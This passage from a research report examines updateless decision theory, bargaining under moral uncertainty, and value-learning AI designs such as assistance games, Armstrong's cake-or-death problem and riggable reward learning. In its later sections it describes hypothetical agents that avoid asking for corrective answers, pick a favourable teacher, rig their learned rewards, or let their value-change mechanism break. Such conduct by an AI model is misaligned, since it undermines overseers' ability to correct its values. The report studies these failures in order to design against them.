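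A more practical reply is that the person might be unable to keep the bargain. In a vast universe, they would have to make large sacrifices for the far future, which might leave them too miserable to work well for years. If they couldn't do it, the utilitarian delegates would have made concessions and got nothing in return. This limits the size of a credible deal, but smaller deals would still be possible. The same commenter added that a philanthropist who splits a budget between near-term and long-term causes would shift money toward the near term on learning that the universe is small, because the long-term opportunities now look less valuable. That explains some shift in the direction the deal requires, but not a complete one, and the deal requires the long-term causes to get nothing.

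Wei Dai offered no specific argument against following the updateless reasoning when asked for one, but said that the conclusion is counterintuitive, that UDT may be wrong, and that nobody knows what UDT implies for humans. Wei Dai returned to the idea in *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018) and granted that a total utilitarian might reject it for various reasons.

### Contracts rewritten with today's evidence

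The same puzzle arises in Lloyd's property-rights model, because it lets theories sign contracts about later choices. Wei Dai raised it again in the comments under *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022), a post that proposes similar internal bargaining. Lloyd accepted the worry and proposed that the agent should honour the contracts the theories would have signed if they had known what the agent knows now. If the utilitarians had known that the universe was small, they would have had no reason to give up votes there, so they keep their share.

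Lloyd works through an example with two theories, T1 and T2, that are equally likely. The agent has 100 units of a resource to spend now on goods G and H. There is a 20 percent chance that it will later receive another 100 units, to spend on goods I and J. The theories score the purchases as follows:

T1: 2g + h + i − 16j

T2: g + 2h − 6i + j

Each letter stands for the number of units spent on that good. J is very bad according to T1, so T1's representative will make concessions to limit spending on it. The two representatives agree to spend everything on H now, as T2's representative prefers. In return, if the second batch arrives, they will spend 75.21 units on I and only 24.79 on J, instead of 50 on each.

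The second batch does arrive. Under what Lloyd calls the Obvious Response, the agent keeps to the contract and buys 75.21 units of I. Lloyd prefers the Nonobvious Response, under which the agent asks what the representatives would have agreed to if they had been certain the batch was coming. They would have agreed to 55.04 units of I.

The difference comes from how many later units T2 gives up in exchange for the protection. Spending the first batch entirely on H loses T1 50 points and gains T2 50. Each later unit moved from J to I gains T1 17 points and loses T2 7. If the units have only a 20 percent chance of arriving, the expected gain and loss are 3.4 and 1.4 points. T1 therefore needs at least 14.7 units to make up for its 50 points, and T2 can give up at most 35.7 without losing more than it gained. Lloyd's bargaining rule takes the midpoint, 25.21. If the units are certain to arrive,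 the limits are 2.9 and 7.1, and the midpoint is 5.04.

Lloyd prefers the second answer on the grounds that T1 shouldn't benefit from the agent's earlier ignorance, and that an agent that keeps the old contract lets the "dead hand" of its past evidence govern it. This reasoning is appealing in the case of Tom and Eve but fits this example less well. Lloyd describes T2 as in some sense insuring T1, and insurance always pays out because of something the parties didn't know when they signed. If an insurer waited for a fire and then paid only what the premium would have bought had the fire been certain, the policy would not provide insurance.

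The table shows each theory's expected score before the agent knows whether the second batch will come. The last row is this report's own calculation.

| What the agent does | First batch | Second batch, if it comes | Expected score on T1 | Expected score on T2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 50 G, 50 H | 50 I, 50 J | 0 | 100 |
| Signs and keeps the contract | 100 H | 75.21 I, 24.79 J | 35.71 | 114.71 |
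| Signs, then revises it | 100 H | 55.04 I, 44.96 J | −32.86 | 142.94 |

An agent that always revises leaves T1 worse off than it would have been with no deal. T1's representative signs anyway because Lloyd stipulates that the representatives expect the agent to enforce contracts about later choices. If the representatives knew about the revisions, T1's would refuse these terms. Without another deal, the scores would go back to 0 and 100, and both representatives would lose a trade they wanted.

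Lloyd applies the same remedy to changes in credence. Suppose T1's representative gives up resources now in return for resources later, and the agent then moves much of its credence from T1 to a third theory. Lloyd thinks T1's claim should shrink, because the agent has largely rejected T1. Lloyd's full rule is that the agent should act as would have been appropriate if it had always had its present evidence and credences.

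These two revisions affect trade differently. Each representative is certain of its own theory, so it expects evidence about values to raise its share on average. It therefore has little reason to avoid contracts under a rule that shrinks its claims if the agent loses confidence in its theory. But the representatives share the agent's evidence about ordinary facts, and they can see that a later revision based on those facts might take away what they gained by trading.

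An agent could therefore shrink a theory's contracts as its credence in that theory falls, and otherwise keep them whatever it learns about the world. This would preserve the insurance but leave the egoists in charge of the small universe, because learning the universe's size is no evidence against utilitarianism. Anyone who finds that unacceptable must give up at least some trades that every theory favoured.

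### The same coin every week

An agent with a single, settled value faces a similar choice between its earlier plan and its later evidence. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) begins with a mugging in which Omega asks for $100 every week, always referring to the same coin toss, which came up tails. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 for every week in which the agent would have paid after tails.

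If each dollar is worth the same however many the agent pays, repetition makes no difference to UDT. Paying every week has a higher expected value under the prior than refusing every week, for the same reason that paying once does. By the hundredth week, the agent has paid $10,000 for the sake of a world that it has known for about two years isn't real. Demski suspects that many readers who would happily pay the first time would feel foolish by then.

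One commenter did not share this intuition and saw no difference between the weekly visits and a single visit in which Omega asks for a recurring payment. Demski conceded that the example conveys the intuition only to people who already have it, and considered another example more persuasive.

In that example, the agent's prior assigns a 50 percent chance to being born in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake, and they greatly reward anyone whose policy matches what an updateful agent would do. The agent finds itself on Earth, where Omega asks for $100. An updateless agent will refuse if the lizards' reward is large enough, even though it knows it is not in Lizard World.

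The agent may refuse to pay Omega even if Lizard World is unlikely, as long as the reward there is large enough. Paying is worth $4,950 on average on Earth, so if Lizard World has probability ℓ and the reward is R, the agent refuses when ℓ × R is greater than (1 − ℓ) × $4,950. R has to exceed $4,950 if the two worlds are equally likely, and about $4.9 million if Lizard World has a probability of one in a thousand. No amount of experience on Earth will change this comparison.

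This matters because an agent that doesn't know what world it is in needs a broad prior, which gives some probability to many possibilities. Demski mentions the Solomonoff prior, which spreads probability over computable worlds and favours simpler ones. A prior that broad will include many lizards. Updateless agents solve problems like the mugging only if nothing else in the prior interferes, and Demski argues that something in a broad prior usually will.

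One commenter asked why this was a special problem for UDT, since an ordinary Bayesian might also start out confident that a god rewards people after death for not eating apples, and never eat one. Demski agreed, but thought the Bayesian was better placed because evidence can lower the probability of such a god, whereas UDT keeps using Lizard World's initial probability. Another commenter suggested that worlds rewarding some behaviour might be balanced by worlds punishing it. Demski accepted that the original claim was too strong, but doubted that everything would cancel out.

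Demski's essay describes a condition called Eventual Learning. At each time, the agent follows UDT with a prior updated on its observations up to some earlier time, and that earlier time advances without limit. With a one-year delay, for example, the agent would pay Omega for 52 weeks, $5,200 in total, and then stop. If Omega tossed a new coin each week, the agent would keep paying, because the latest toss would always be too recent for the prior to include. Demski offers the condition mainly to show how UDT and learning can conflict, and does not fully endorse it.

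In the essay, an imaginary critic objects that UDT departs from the best play in its actual world only when it has a good reason, and that Eventual Learning tells the agent to ignore that reason. Demski answers that a reason that comes from the prior is only as good as the prior. The critic also argues that an agent that updates will want to rewrite itself to stop updating. Demski replies that no one has proved that a UDT agent would leave itself unchanged, and that an agent clever enough to see UDT's trouble with learning might well want to change.

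### A budget of $500

If the branches of a coin toss bargain with each other, the agent might pay Omega sometimes without paying forever. Demski illustrates this with an agent that has $500 and will receive five offers, all tied to one coin toss. It chooses how often to say yes by maximizing the product of the money it would end up with after heads and after tails. This is Nash bargaining between the two branches, with a disagreement point of $0 for each.

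| Times the agent says yes | Final money after heads | Final money after tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

Paying twice gives the largest product. An agent that maximised expected dollars would pay all five times, which yields an average of $25,250, compared with $10,400 for paying twice.

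The result depends heavily on the disagreement point, which is what happens if the branches fail to agree. The natural choice is that the agent refuses every offer and has $500 either way. Compared with that outcome, the tails branch would veto any payment, as it would in the single mugging. Demski acknowledges that the paying branch has nothing to gain from this bargain, and imagines the payments as part of some larger bargain.

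The calculation also works without bargaining. Maximizing the Nash product is equivalent to maximizing a sum of logarithms, so a plain UDT agent that starts with $500 and values money logarithmically would also pay twice. People tend to care less about each extra dollar as they get richer, so part of the discomfort with the weekly mugging may be ordinary caution about losing everything. A UDT agent can have that caution without learning anything about the coin.

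### Possibilities that nobody had considered

So far the agent's prior has included every relevant possibility from the start. Real agents haven't thought of every relevant possibility, and they can't give a sensible probability to one they haven't thought of. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) ask what an updateless agent should do when it thinks of such a possibility after settling on a policy.

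A closed-minded agent ignores the discovery and carries on as before. An open-minded agent works out what prior it should have started with if it had known of the new possibility, then follows whichever policy still available to it is best by that prior. This differs from updating because the agent doesn't use what it has observed since the start to decide which possibility is true.

The main example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. Alice plays against an opponent who moves first but can predict her policy perfectly. She gets 0 if she dares and the opponent swerves, −1 if she swerves and the opponent dares, and −10 if they crash. An opponent who foresees that she will always dare will swerve, so she plans to dare whatever happens. To her surprise, the opponent dares. It then occurs to her for the first time that some opponents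 may be "crazy", daring no matter what she does.

An updateful Alice would swerve, which is why an opponent who can predict her would dare. A closed-minded Alice would dare. An open-minded Alice bases her choice on the probability she should have assigned to crazy opponents before the game. If that probability is 1 in 20, a policy of daring loses her 0.5 on average and a policy of swerving loses her 1, so she dares and they crash. If it is 1 in 5, daring loses her 2 on average, so she swerves. The two policies lose the same amount at 1 in 10.

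Open-mindedness can leave an agent open to exploitation. If Alice's revised prior would lead her to swerve, a sane opponent can dare on purpose to make her consider crazy opponents. She then gets −1 against someone who would have swerved against a closed-minded Alice. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both avoid this kind of exploitation and follow the policy that looks best by its revised prior. They prefer following that policy and accept that others may sometimes exploit the agent.

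This remedy changes less than Lloyd's. Lloyd rewrites the old contract with today's evidence, whereas an open-minded agent rewrites it only with today's list of possibilities. A person who had always given even odds to a small universe would stay bound by the deal between the utilitarians and the egoists. Someone who had never imagined a limit on computation would revise their prior to include one, and might then find that their delegates would have made the same deal. In Lloyd's example, the agent knew from the start that a second batch had a 20 percent chance, so an open-minded agent would buy the full 75.21 units.

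### Not knowing which prior one endorses

Macé and colleagues leave open how agents should respond to new principles for setting priors, and whether they should be open-minded about their values too. Demski's essay addresses priors through an imaginary critic, who insists that an agent has no choice but to trust its own prior because, in the agent's own judgment, nothing describes reality better. Demski answers that this holds only for alternatives the agent can spell out in full. For example, Alice can believe that Bob's probabilities are better than hers, or that her own will be better next year, without knowing what those probabilities are.

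Suppose people have found the correct human utility function and can build a machine that follows UDT. They still have to choose its prior. The critic suggests the human prior, but nobody knows exactly what that is. Suppose they have narrowed it down to two candidates, P1 and P2, and the machine will be able to work out which one people endorse. P2 is so bad that a machine that gave P2 half the weight would cause a catastrophe by the standards of P1. The critic agrees that the machine should update on which prior is right in this case. Demski replies that people are in the same position, because they are also still finding out which prior they endorse.

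Lizard World shows how this could go wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that P1 gives Lizard World no probability, P2 gives it one half, and the reward there for refusing Omega on Earth is $20,000. A machine that weights the two priors equally gives Lizard World a probability of one quarter. Refusing is then worth 0.25 × $20,000 = $5,000, and paying is worth 0.75 × $4,950, or about $3,700. If the lizards reward only agents that would refuse no matter which prior people endorse, the machine still refuses after it learns that people endorse P1, even though P1 rules out Lizard World. A machine that updated on which prior people endorse would pay.

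In the comments, cousin_it doubted that this required a new decision theory. In an example with two envelopes, one contains $100, opening the other loses $10,000, and a long computation reveals which is which. Plain UDT does the computation if it has time and otherwise opens neither envelope. Demski replied with an early version of the puppies and rainbows example, in which nosy hypotheses stop plain UDT from learning. Lizard World is the counterpart of a nosy value, since a reward in one world depends on what the agent does in another.

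### Evidence about the world and evidence about values

Most of these disputes concern evidence about the world: the size of the universe, the arrival of a second batch, the coin, the lizards and the crazy driver. Such evidence changes what the agent can achieve, but it doesn't count against any of its values. So an agent that abandons its plan has to explain why it would break an arrangement that its values approved beforehand, when none of them has lost its claim to what was agreed.

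Lloyd's shift of credence from T1 to a third theory and the discovery that humans love puppies both involve evidence about values. In both cases, the evidence undermines one of the parties to the bargain, so the objections to letting a refuted hypothesis compete with the true one apply. These objections have no counterpart in the mugging, because a dollar is worth having whichever way the coin lands.

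The question of which prior to endorse falls between the two. It is about probabilities, but an agent can't settle it just by observing how coins land. Demski compares it to a moral question and thinks answering it requires a standard for priors beyond accuracy. An agent that answers it wrongly will misjudge every plan, including its plan for correcting the answer.

One could therefore build an agent that is updateless about the world and updateful about its values and the prior it endorses. A forum contributor has questioned whether this makes sense, because probabilities and utilities are partly interchangeable. If the agent halves the probability of a hypothesis and doubles all of that hypothesis's utilities, every expected score stays the same, so we can't separate the agent's beliefs from its values by looking at its choices. This is a difficulty for a rule that treats the two separately.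 It is less of a problem for Geometric UDT, because doubling a hypothesis's utilities doesn't change which policies meet that hypothesis's guarantee, though somebody still has to decide which possibilities count as separate hypotheses.

A reviewer of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* would instead have an agent keep reasoning from its prior about physical facts but update on what it learns about logic. Such an agent might pay Omega when the outcome depends on a coin flip but not when it depends on a digit of pi, as one commenter was inclined to do.

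### Whether any update is safe

Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on these problems, doubts that any such dividing line can hold in general. When Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, objected that an updateless agent can always learn and then react as its past self would have wanted, Soto agreed. The difficulty is deciding which information should affect the agent's actions. Acting on a fact lets the agent respond better to the world it is in, but it can also let others exploit that response, as Alice's opponent does.

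Soto sees no reason to exempt facts about which beliefs or values one endorses, since they are part of reality like any other facts and somebody could punish an agent for acting on them. Acting on them gives up some of the advantages of sticking to a policy, but ignoring them may leave an agent stuck with its first mistakes forever. Soto recommends giving up the search for a general solution and instead studying which kinds of information seem safe in the actual world.

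Demski is willing to assume that nobody punishes such updates when proving theorems, as long as the resulting theory behaves sensibly when somebody does. Demski also thinks an agent can get some of both benefits by accepting Omega's offer a limited number of times or in a fraction of cases. Soto answered that this doesn't remove the conflict, since in each case the agent either lets the information affect its choice or doesn't. Demski saw no contradiction, because the agent can let information affect its choice in some cases and not in others.

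They are both right about the cakes. In the $500 example, the agent pays twice and refuses three times, but each time it is still choosing between the two branches. Soto's broader point is harder to answer. For any fact, one can describe a predictor that punishes an agent for acting on it and a world where ignoring it is ruinous. The agent has to judge how likely each of these is, starting from some prior.

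## What follows for AI systems that learn what to value

Designers of value-learning systems rarely discuss whether a candidate value should count in worlds where it is false, but how they specify a system's goal commits them to an answer.

### The human's goal as a hidden fact

One widely studied design is the assistance game. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter, θ, that describes what the human wants. Chance draws θ and the state of the world at the start. Both players know the prior over θ, but only the human sees its value, so the robot has to infer it from what the human does.

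In their example, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items in any mix, and then the robot makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. To add some figures, suppose that every θ is equally likely and the true one is 0.52. A human who ignored the robot would make two paperclips. The robot would infer that θ is above one half, 0.75 on average, and make 90 more paperclips, for a total value of 92 × 0.52 = 47.8. If the human instead makes one of each, and the robot infers that the two items are worth about the same, it makes 50 of each and the total is 51. The human's own items are worth 0.04 less, but the total rises by about 3, so the human has a reason to teach the robot.

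The reward depends on what the players did and on the randomly drawn θ. It has no term for what the robot would have done under a different θ, so every candidate has zero reach. Assistance games therefore illustrate well why an updateless agent can still learn. The best pair of policies is the one the human and the robot would pick using the prior if they could coordinate before the human saw θ. Yet Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that in some best pair, the robot's policy depends only on the current state of the world and the robot's posterior over θ.

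That proof would fail for nosy humans. For example, a human who wants paperclips might also care what the robot would have made for a human who wanted staples. The reward would then have to depend on the robot's whole policy, and the robot could no longer choose its actions from the posterior alone.

Newer work keeps the same structure. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the human knows an objective that the robot doesn't, and the robot acts on a posterior. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) has the human and robot play repeatedly and gives efficient learning algorithms for both. It measures how far their total reward falls short of a set fraction of what the best joint policy would have earned in hindsight. Here too, the reward depends only on the players' actions and the human's private state.

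### Keeping an updateless system teachable

An updateless system with nosy values in its prior may have decided what to do before it observes anyone, like the machine that makes rainbows everywhere. The most direct remedy is to give nosy hypotheses zero probability. *Geometric UDT* objects that human values may well be nosy, in which case the designer would have ruled out the correct hypothesis.

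Suppose humans really are fully nosy and the prior for rainbows is 0.99. By this report's calculation, that mistake would lower the expected score from 198, for always making rainbows, to 99.9, for following the evidence. But the points that rainbow-lovers lose are all for rainbows in a puppy-world that never came about. A builder who isn't sure that people have nosy values might readily accept that loss, since the opposite mistake leaves puppy-lovers without any puppies.

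It may be harder to find the nosy hypotheses than to justify removing them. A hypothesis doesn't have to mention other worlds to be nosy, as the Game of Life example showed. A designer who gets hypotheses from machine learning would have to check each one, and the check would have to be nearly perfect, because even a 1 percent share for a nosy version can stop a confident machine from learning.

Bargaining keeps the nosy hypotheses and guarantees each one what an updateful machine would have given it, but it can't reach a deal when some hypotheses are near-opposites of others. Suppose the office robot has no evidence yet and considers two hypotheses, that only paperclips matter and that only staples do. Without a deal, it tosses a coin and makes 90 of one kind, an average of 45 of each. Making 50 of each is better on both hypotheses. But if the robot also considers a third hypothesis, however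 improbable, on which every paperclip does harm, raising the expected number of paperclips from 45 to 50 breaks that hypothesis's guarantee and rules out the deal. Learned sets of hypotheses easily contain such members when reward is a weighted sum of features, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume for their approximate algorithm.

A third remedy is to have the system match the humans it observes, instead of trying to make every possible world right by whatever standard it learns. It is unclear what the system should match. If it copies what people do, it can at best equal them. *What is ambitious value learning?*, a forum essay, contrasts such imitation with learning a utility function that a more capable system could use to do better for people than they could themselves. To match what people value, the system has to infer values from behaviour. Many different goals fit the same behaviour,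 so it also needs a model of which actions were mistakes.

A commenter on that essay suggested learning in two stages. The system would first learn how people want to work out their values, perhaps somewhere safe with time to think and talk to others. It would then learn those values only from how people lived under those conditions. The author replied that this assumes people aren't mistaken about how they want their lives to go. The commenter agreed that people almost certainly are mistaken about that.

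Matching also assumes that people's values don't change. The same discussion raised the possibility that people could end up with different life goals depending on which convincing moral argument they hear. In an assistance game, θ is drawn at random before the robot acts. But if people's values depend partly on what they hear, and a system chooses what they hear, the system can make its task easier by changing the values it is supposed to match.

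### Cake or death

In the puppies and rainbows example, the machine could not affect what humans valued. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) studies agents that can affect which value they will come to count as correct. Its main example, "cake or death", is named after an Eddie Izzard sketch. An agent assigns probability one half to a value on which cakes are good and one half to a value on which deaths are good. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. Before it chooses, it can ask which value is right, and the answer will settle the matter for it.

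If each value counts only where it is true, the agent should ask. Half the time it will bake a cake worth 1, and half the time it will cause three deaths worth 3, for an average of 2. Without asking, its best option is to cause three deaths, which is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

A small design mistake reverses this: the agent judges its future acts by its present, divided values. After asking, it will either bake a cake, which it now scores at 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, or cause three deaths, which it now scores at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Asking therefore scores 1 on average, so the agent prefers to cause the three deaths without asking, for 1.5. Armstrong calls this the naive cake or death problem and warns that designers can easily make the mistake without noticing.

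The naive agent is a nosy one in disguise. It gives each value its prior weight even in the world where the answer has refuted that value, which is full reach. With a reach of k, asking scores 2 and causing three deaths without asking scores 1.5 + 1.5k, so the agent stops asking once k passes one third. (At full reach these totals are 2 and 3, twice Armstrong's figures, because reach adds up the two worlds where Armstrong averages them.)

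Armstrong's "sophisticated" problem arises even with zero reach. Here the agent has worked out from earlier observations that it will hear "cake" if it asks. Asking leads to one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, the question remains unsettled under its rule, so both values keep their probability of one half and three deaths are worth 1.5. The agent therefore avoids asking. A child who takes a cookie without asking, because they know a parent would forbid it, exploits the same gap between being told something and knowing what one would be told.

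The agent can instead have an incentive to ask. If it could make three cakes or one death, it would score 1.5 without asking and 3 after hearing "cake". It would give up as much as 1.5 points to hear an answer that it could already predict.

Both distortions vanish if the agent can't expect any of its acts to shift its values in a particular direction. Armstrong's condition, "conservation of expected ethics", is that for every value v and every act a,

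expected probability of v after act a = present probability of v.

This mirrors the rule for evidence that made delegates who share the agent's beliefs indifferent to moral inquiry. The agent in the sophisticated problem breaks it, because asking is certain to raise the probability of the cake value from 0.5 to 1. An agent that obeyed the rule would already be certain of the cake value, so it would bake the cake whether or not it asked, and would gain nothing by asking.

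The condition isn't quite enough. Suppose the agent knows that it can make three of one thing and one of the other, and that it will find out which is which before it acts. It expects 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 from making whatever is easy. Then a reliable source offers to tell it whether the right value is the easy one or the hard one, and it foresees that the answer will be "the hard one". Hearing this would reduce its expected score to 1, so it avoids the source. Yet the probability of each value stays at one half on average whether or not it listens. Armstrong therefore requires the equation to hold given any fact h:

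expected probability of v given h, after act a = present probability of v given h.

If h is "deaths are easy", the agent knows that listening would reduce the probability of the death value given h to zero, so that probability must already be zero. Making the easy thing is then worth nothing even if the agent never listens, so it gains nothing by not listening.

An agent that meets this stronger condition seeks information about values only to make better decisions. Armstrong doesn't know how to build one and suspects that requiring the equation to hold for every possible fact may be too strict to be useful.

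### Compensating an agent for a change of values

Armstrong also offers something easier to build. When the agent's utility function changes from u to v, the designer adds constants so that its overall score becomes

v − (expected v if the change goes through) + (expected u if the change is blocked).

In the sophisticated problem, an agent that asks and bakes one cake scores 1 − 1 + 1.5 = 1.5, the same as if it hadn't asked. If it could make three cakes, it would score 3 − 3 + 1.5 = 1.5, so it would gain nothing from being told "cake" then either. *Proper value learning through indifference*, a forum essay on the same proposal, compares this to a donor who gives £10 a day to a malaria charity and thinks a pound to Oxfam does a tenth as much good. The donor loses nothing by switching to Oxfam if somebody else gives £9 to the malaria charity.

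The drawback is that each value counts only while the agent holds it. Armstrong grants that such an agent would sacrifice anything it will value later for a tiny gain by its present values. It might also let the mechanism for changing its values break down, or build helpers that lack it. A commenter on the essay objected that the agent only holds still while others force values on it, which isn't learning values.

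Another participant explained why a designer might settle for that. An agent can safely look for its "true utility function" only if it thinks nothing it does can affect whatever defines that function, and nobody knows how to write such a definition for an early system. Giving the system an input field that its programmers control is much easier. The designer then has to keep the system from caring what goes into the field, which is what the constants are meant to do.

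### Rigging the lesson

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) define more exactly than earlier work when a learner can influence what it learns to value. They call a learning process uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not change. The hidden θ of an assistance game works this way. They call a process unriggable if it has the weaker property that the agent's choice of policy doesn't change the reward function it expects, on average, to end up with.

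Their chess example shows that unriggable learning can still go badly. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards but not the sides. The chance that it ends up rewarded for a white win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent swaps, because it is then rewarded for losing, which is much easier to do on purpose than winning.

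Riggable learning is worse, because an agent may accept a loss on every reward function it is considering. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a child who will become whatever a parent advises, a banker for a reward of 10 or a doctor for a reward of 1. The mother is sure to say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child will ask the mother even if doing so lowers the reward by 1 under either career, because 10 − 1 is more than the 1 it would get by asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the reward functions of any riggable process can be relabelled so that the agent makes such a sacrifice.

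Their remedy is to define the reward by what would have happened without the agent's interference. An agent told to maximise the reward that somebody will write in an envelope an hour from now can write the number itself. If the reward is instead what that person would have written had nobody switched the agent on, writing in the envelope doesn't change it.

They tested this with a simulated robot on a grid of four squares by three. Money lay one step north of the robot's starting square, worth 10 if "banker" was the right reward, and a stethoscope lay one step south, worth 1 if "doctor" was. The father stood one step west and the mother two steps east, and each move cost 0.1. The standard learner gave both careers even odds until it asked a parent, then adopted the first answer it got. The counterfactual learner treated whatever the mother would say as correct, and they judged both learners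 by that standard. They trained each learner 1,000 times.

| What the robot knows about the answers | Standard learner | Counterfactual learner |
|---|---|---|
| Mother would say banker, father doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money: 9.5 | Takes the money: 9.9 |
| Both would say doctor | Takes the money without asking: 4.9 by its own count, −0.1 in truth | Takes the stethoscope: 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer: 5.2 by its own count, 2.45 in truth | Asks the mother: 5.0 |
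| Both agree, on either career with equal odds | Asks the father: 5.2 | Asks the father: 5.2 |

The second row is a version of the "cake or death" problem involving a robot. The standard learner has all the information it needs to predict the answer "doctor", but it scores higher by its own measure if it never hears that answer.

This fault is separate from the one caused by nosy values, so fixing one doesn't fix the other. In the puppies and rainbows example, learning is uninfluenceable because the machine can't change what humans value, but a nosy updateless machine still ignores what it learns. The robot on the grid has no nosy values, but it still avoids learning or picks its teacher. A designer who wants a system to learn and then act on what it learns has to rule out both faults.

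The drawback of ruling out influence is that designers must settle a great deal in advance, even what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Armstrong and colleagues expect almost any learning process that humans can modify while it runs to be riggable.

### Moral theories at the switch

Experiments on agents with several moral theories have mostly dealt with how to combine the theories, not how to learn which is right. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) trained simple agents on grid versions of the trolley problem. They point out that an ordinary learning algorithm can maximise expected choiceworthiness if its reward is the sum of the theories' scores weighted by credence. But that requires the scores to be on a common scale, so they tested two voting systems that don't need one.

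In Nash voting, each theory has a budget of votes for the whole episode and learns how to use it against the other theories. In variance voting, the agent divides each theory's scores by their typical spread, then adds them up, weighted by its credence in each theory. One test offered three options, with X people on the main track.

| Option | Utilitarian score | Deontological score |
|---|---|---|
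| Push a large man onto the track | −1 | −4 |
| Divert the trolley into two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −X | 0 |

Diverting the trolley is an obvious compromise when X is large, but under Nash voting the agents essentially never chose it. The agent for the theory with more credence used all its votes on its favourite option and won. The compromise sometimes appeared when the agents trained without knowing which opponent they faced, so part of the problem was that they could anticipate each other too well. Newberry and Ord give their imaginary delegates a false belief in a lottery to stop majorities from dominating in this way. Variance voting chose the compromise whenever the credences were fairly close.

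Variance voting failed in another case, when Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" button to the standard problem, in which the agent can divert the trolley into one person. The button scored −300 for utilitarianism and −10 for deontology. Pressing it is never the best option under either theory, but adding it made the agent do nothing in many cases where it would otherwise have diverted the trolley. The button increases the spread of the utilitarian scores far more than that of the deontological ones, so the utilitarian gap between one death and many counts for less once the scores are normalized. By this report's calculation, for a single choice with ten people on the track, the credence in utilitarianism needed to divert the trolley rises from 0.5 to about 0.77.

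These agents never receive evidence about which theory is right, because Ecoffet and Lehman assume that a designer sets the credences. The researchers can change the credences without retraining the agent, but the agent can't revise them itself, which they leave to future work. Each theory keeps the same weight throughout an episode, as it would with full reach, so the experiment can't distinguish between the answers compared here.

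*Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) presents a formal model in which credences change with circumstances. A firefighting robot in a blockaded hospital can save either one unconscious patient or a stock of insulin that many others may need. It has little time to forecast how long the blockade will last, so it lowers its credence in utilitarianism for the option that depends on the forecast. Szabo and Modgil prove that expected choiceworthiness can then select one option over another that every theory ranks higher. As an invented example, suppose two theories start with equal credence, and the first scores two acts 10 and 9 while the second scores them 2 and 1. If the first theory's credence shrinks to a tenth of its size for the first act only, and the agent rescales the credences to add up to one, the first act's expected score is about 2.7 and the second's is 5.

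Szabo and Modgil regard this as a version of a known statistical paradox and not necessarily a fault. It looks more like the agent is doubting the wrong thing. An agent that distrusts its forecast of the blockade is unsure of a fact, and it could lower the expected number of lives that the insulin will save without changing its credence in utilitarianism. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness would then never lead it to choose an act that every theory ranks lower.

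### Parliaments of language models

Language models make it easy to fill a moral parliament, since a model can be prompted to represent any theory. In *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025) had a model score actions from five moral outlooks (consequentialist, deontological, virtue, care and social justice ethics). They combined the scores into a reward for fine-tuning a separate agent, and report more consistent behaviour than with other ways of combining the scores.

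Their method comes from engineering, where it combines readings from several sensors. It gives less credibility, and so less weight, to an outlook that conflicts with the others. This makes more sense for thermometers than for moral theories. A thermometer reading far from the rest probably comes from a broken thermometer, but a moral theory can disagree with the others and still be right, and moral parliaments exist largely to protect theories in that position. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) also builds a consensus, from several models' ratings of scenarios under each theory. It weights each model by its estimated reliability, then adjusts the models that differ most from the consensus.

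Other proposals resemble the philosophers' rules more closely. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) suggests building Nash's product, or a rule that favours the worst-off group, into the reward used to train language models, but it doesn't measure the effect. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) drops credences and ranks the theories, so that any gain on a higher-ranked theory outweighs every gain on a lower-ranked one. *MET* (2026) prompts the model to choose among several ways to handle moral uncertainty, including committing to one theory, following the most probable answer, maximising expected value and avoiding the worst outcome. Its evaluation measures whether the model reaches the expected verdicts on a multilingual test of moral exceptions, but not whether it followed the method it chose.

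A parliament of models also needs delegates that keep representing their assigned theories during discussion. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that they will. Language models that discussed moral dilemmas in groups became more willing to sacrifice or harm a few people for a greater total benefit than they were alone. Groups of people show a similar shift, but the causes seemed to differ in most of the models. A theory's influence in a moral parliament is supposed to come from the agent's credence in it and from deals between delegates. If discussion itself pulls delegates towards one theory, that theory gains influence that the agent's credences did not give it.

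### How far this bears on systems in use

Developers don't build today's language models as explicit updateless maximisers with a prior over values, and the models' moral choices don't look like those of such a maximiser. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests whether the models' choices between competing values could have come from any process that ranks those values, allowing for some randomness. Most sets of choices supported only weak or unstable rankings. If a system has no stable weights for different values in this world, it makes little sense to ask what weights it gives them in other worlds.

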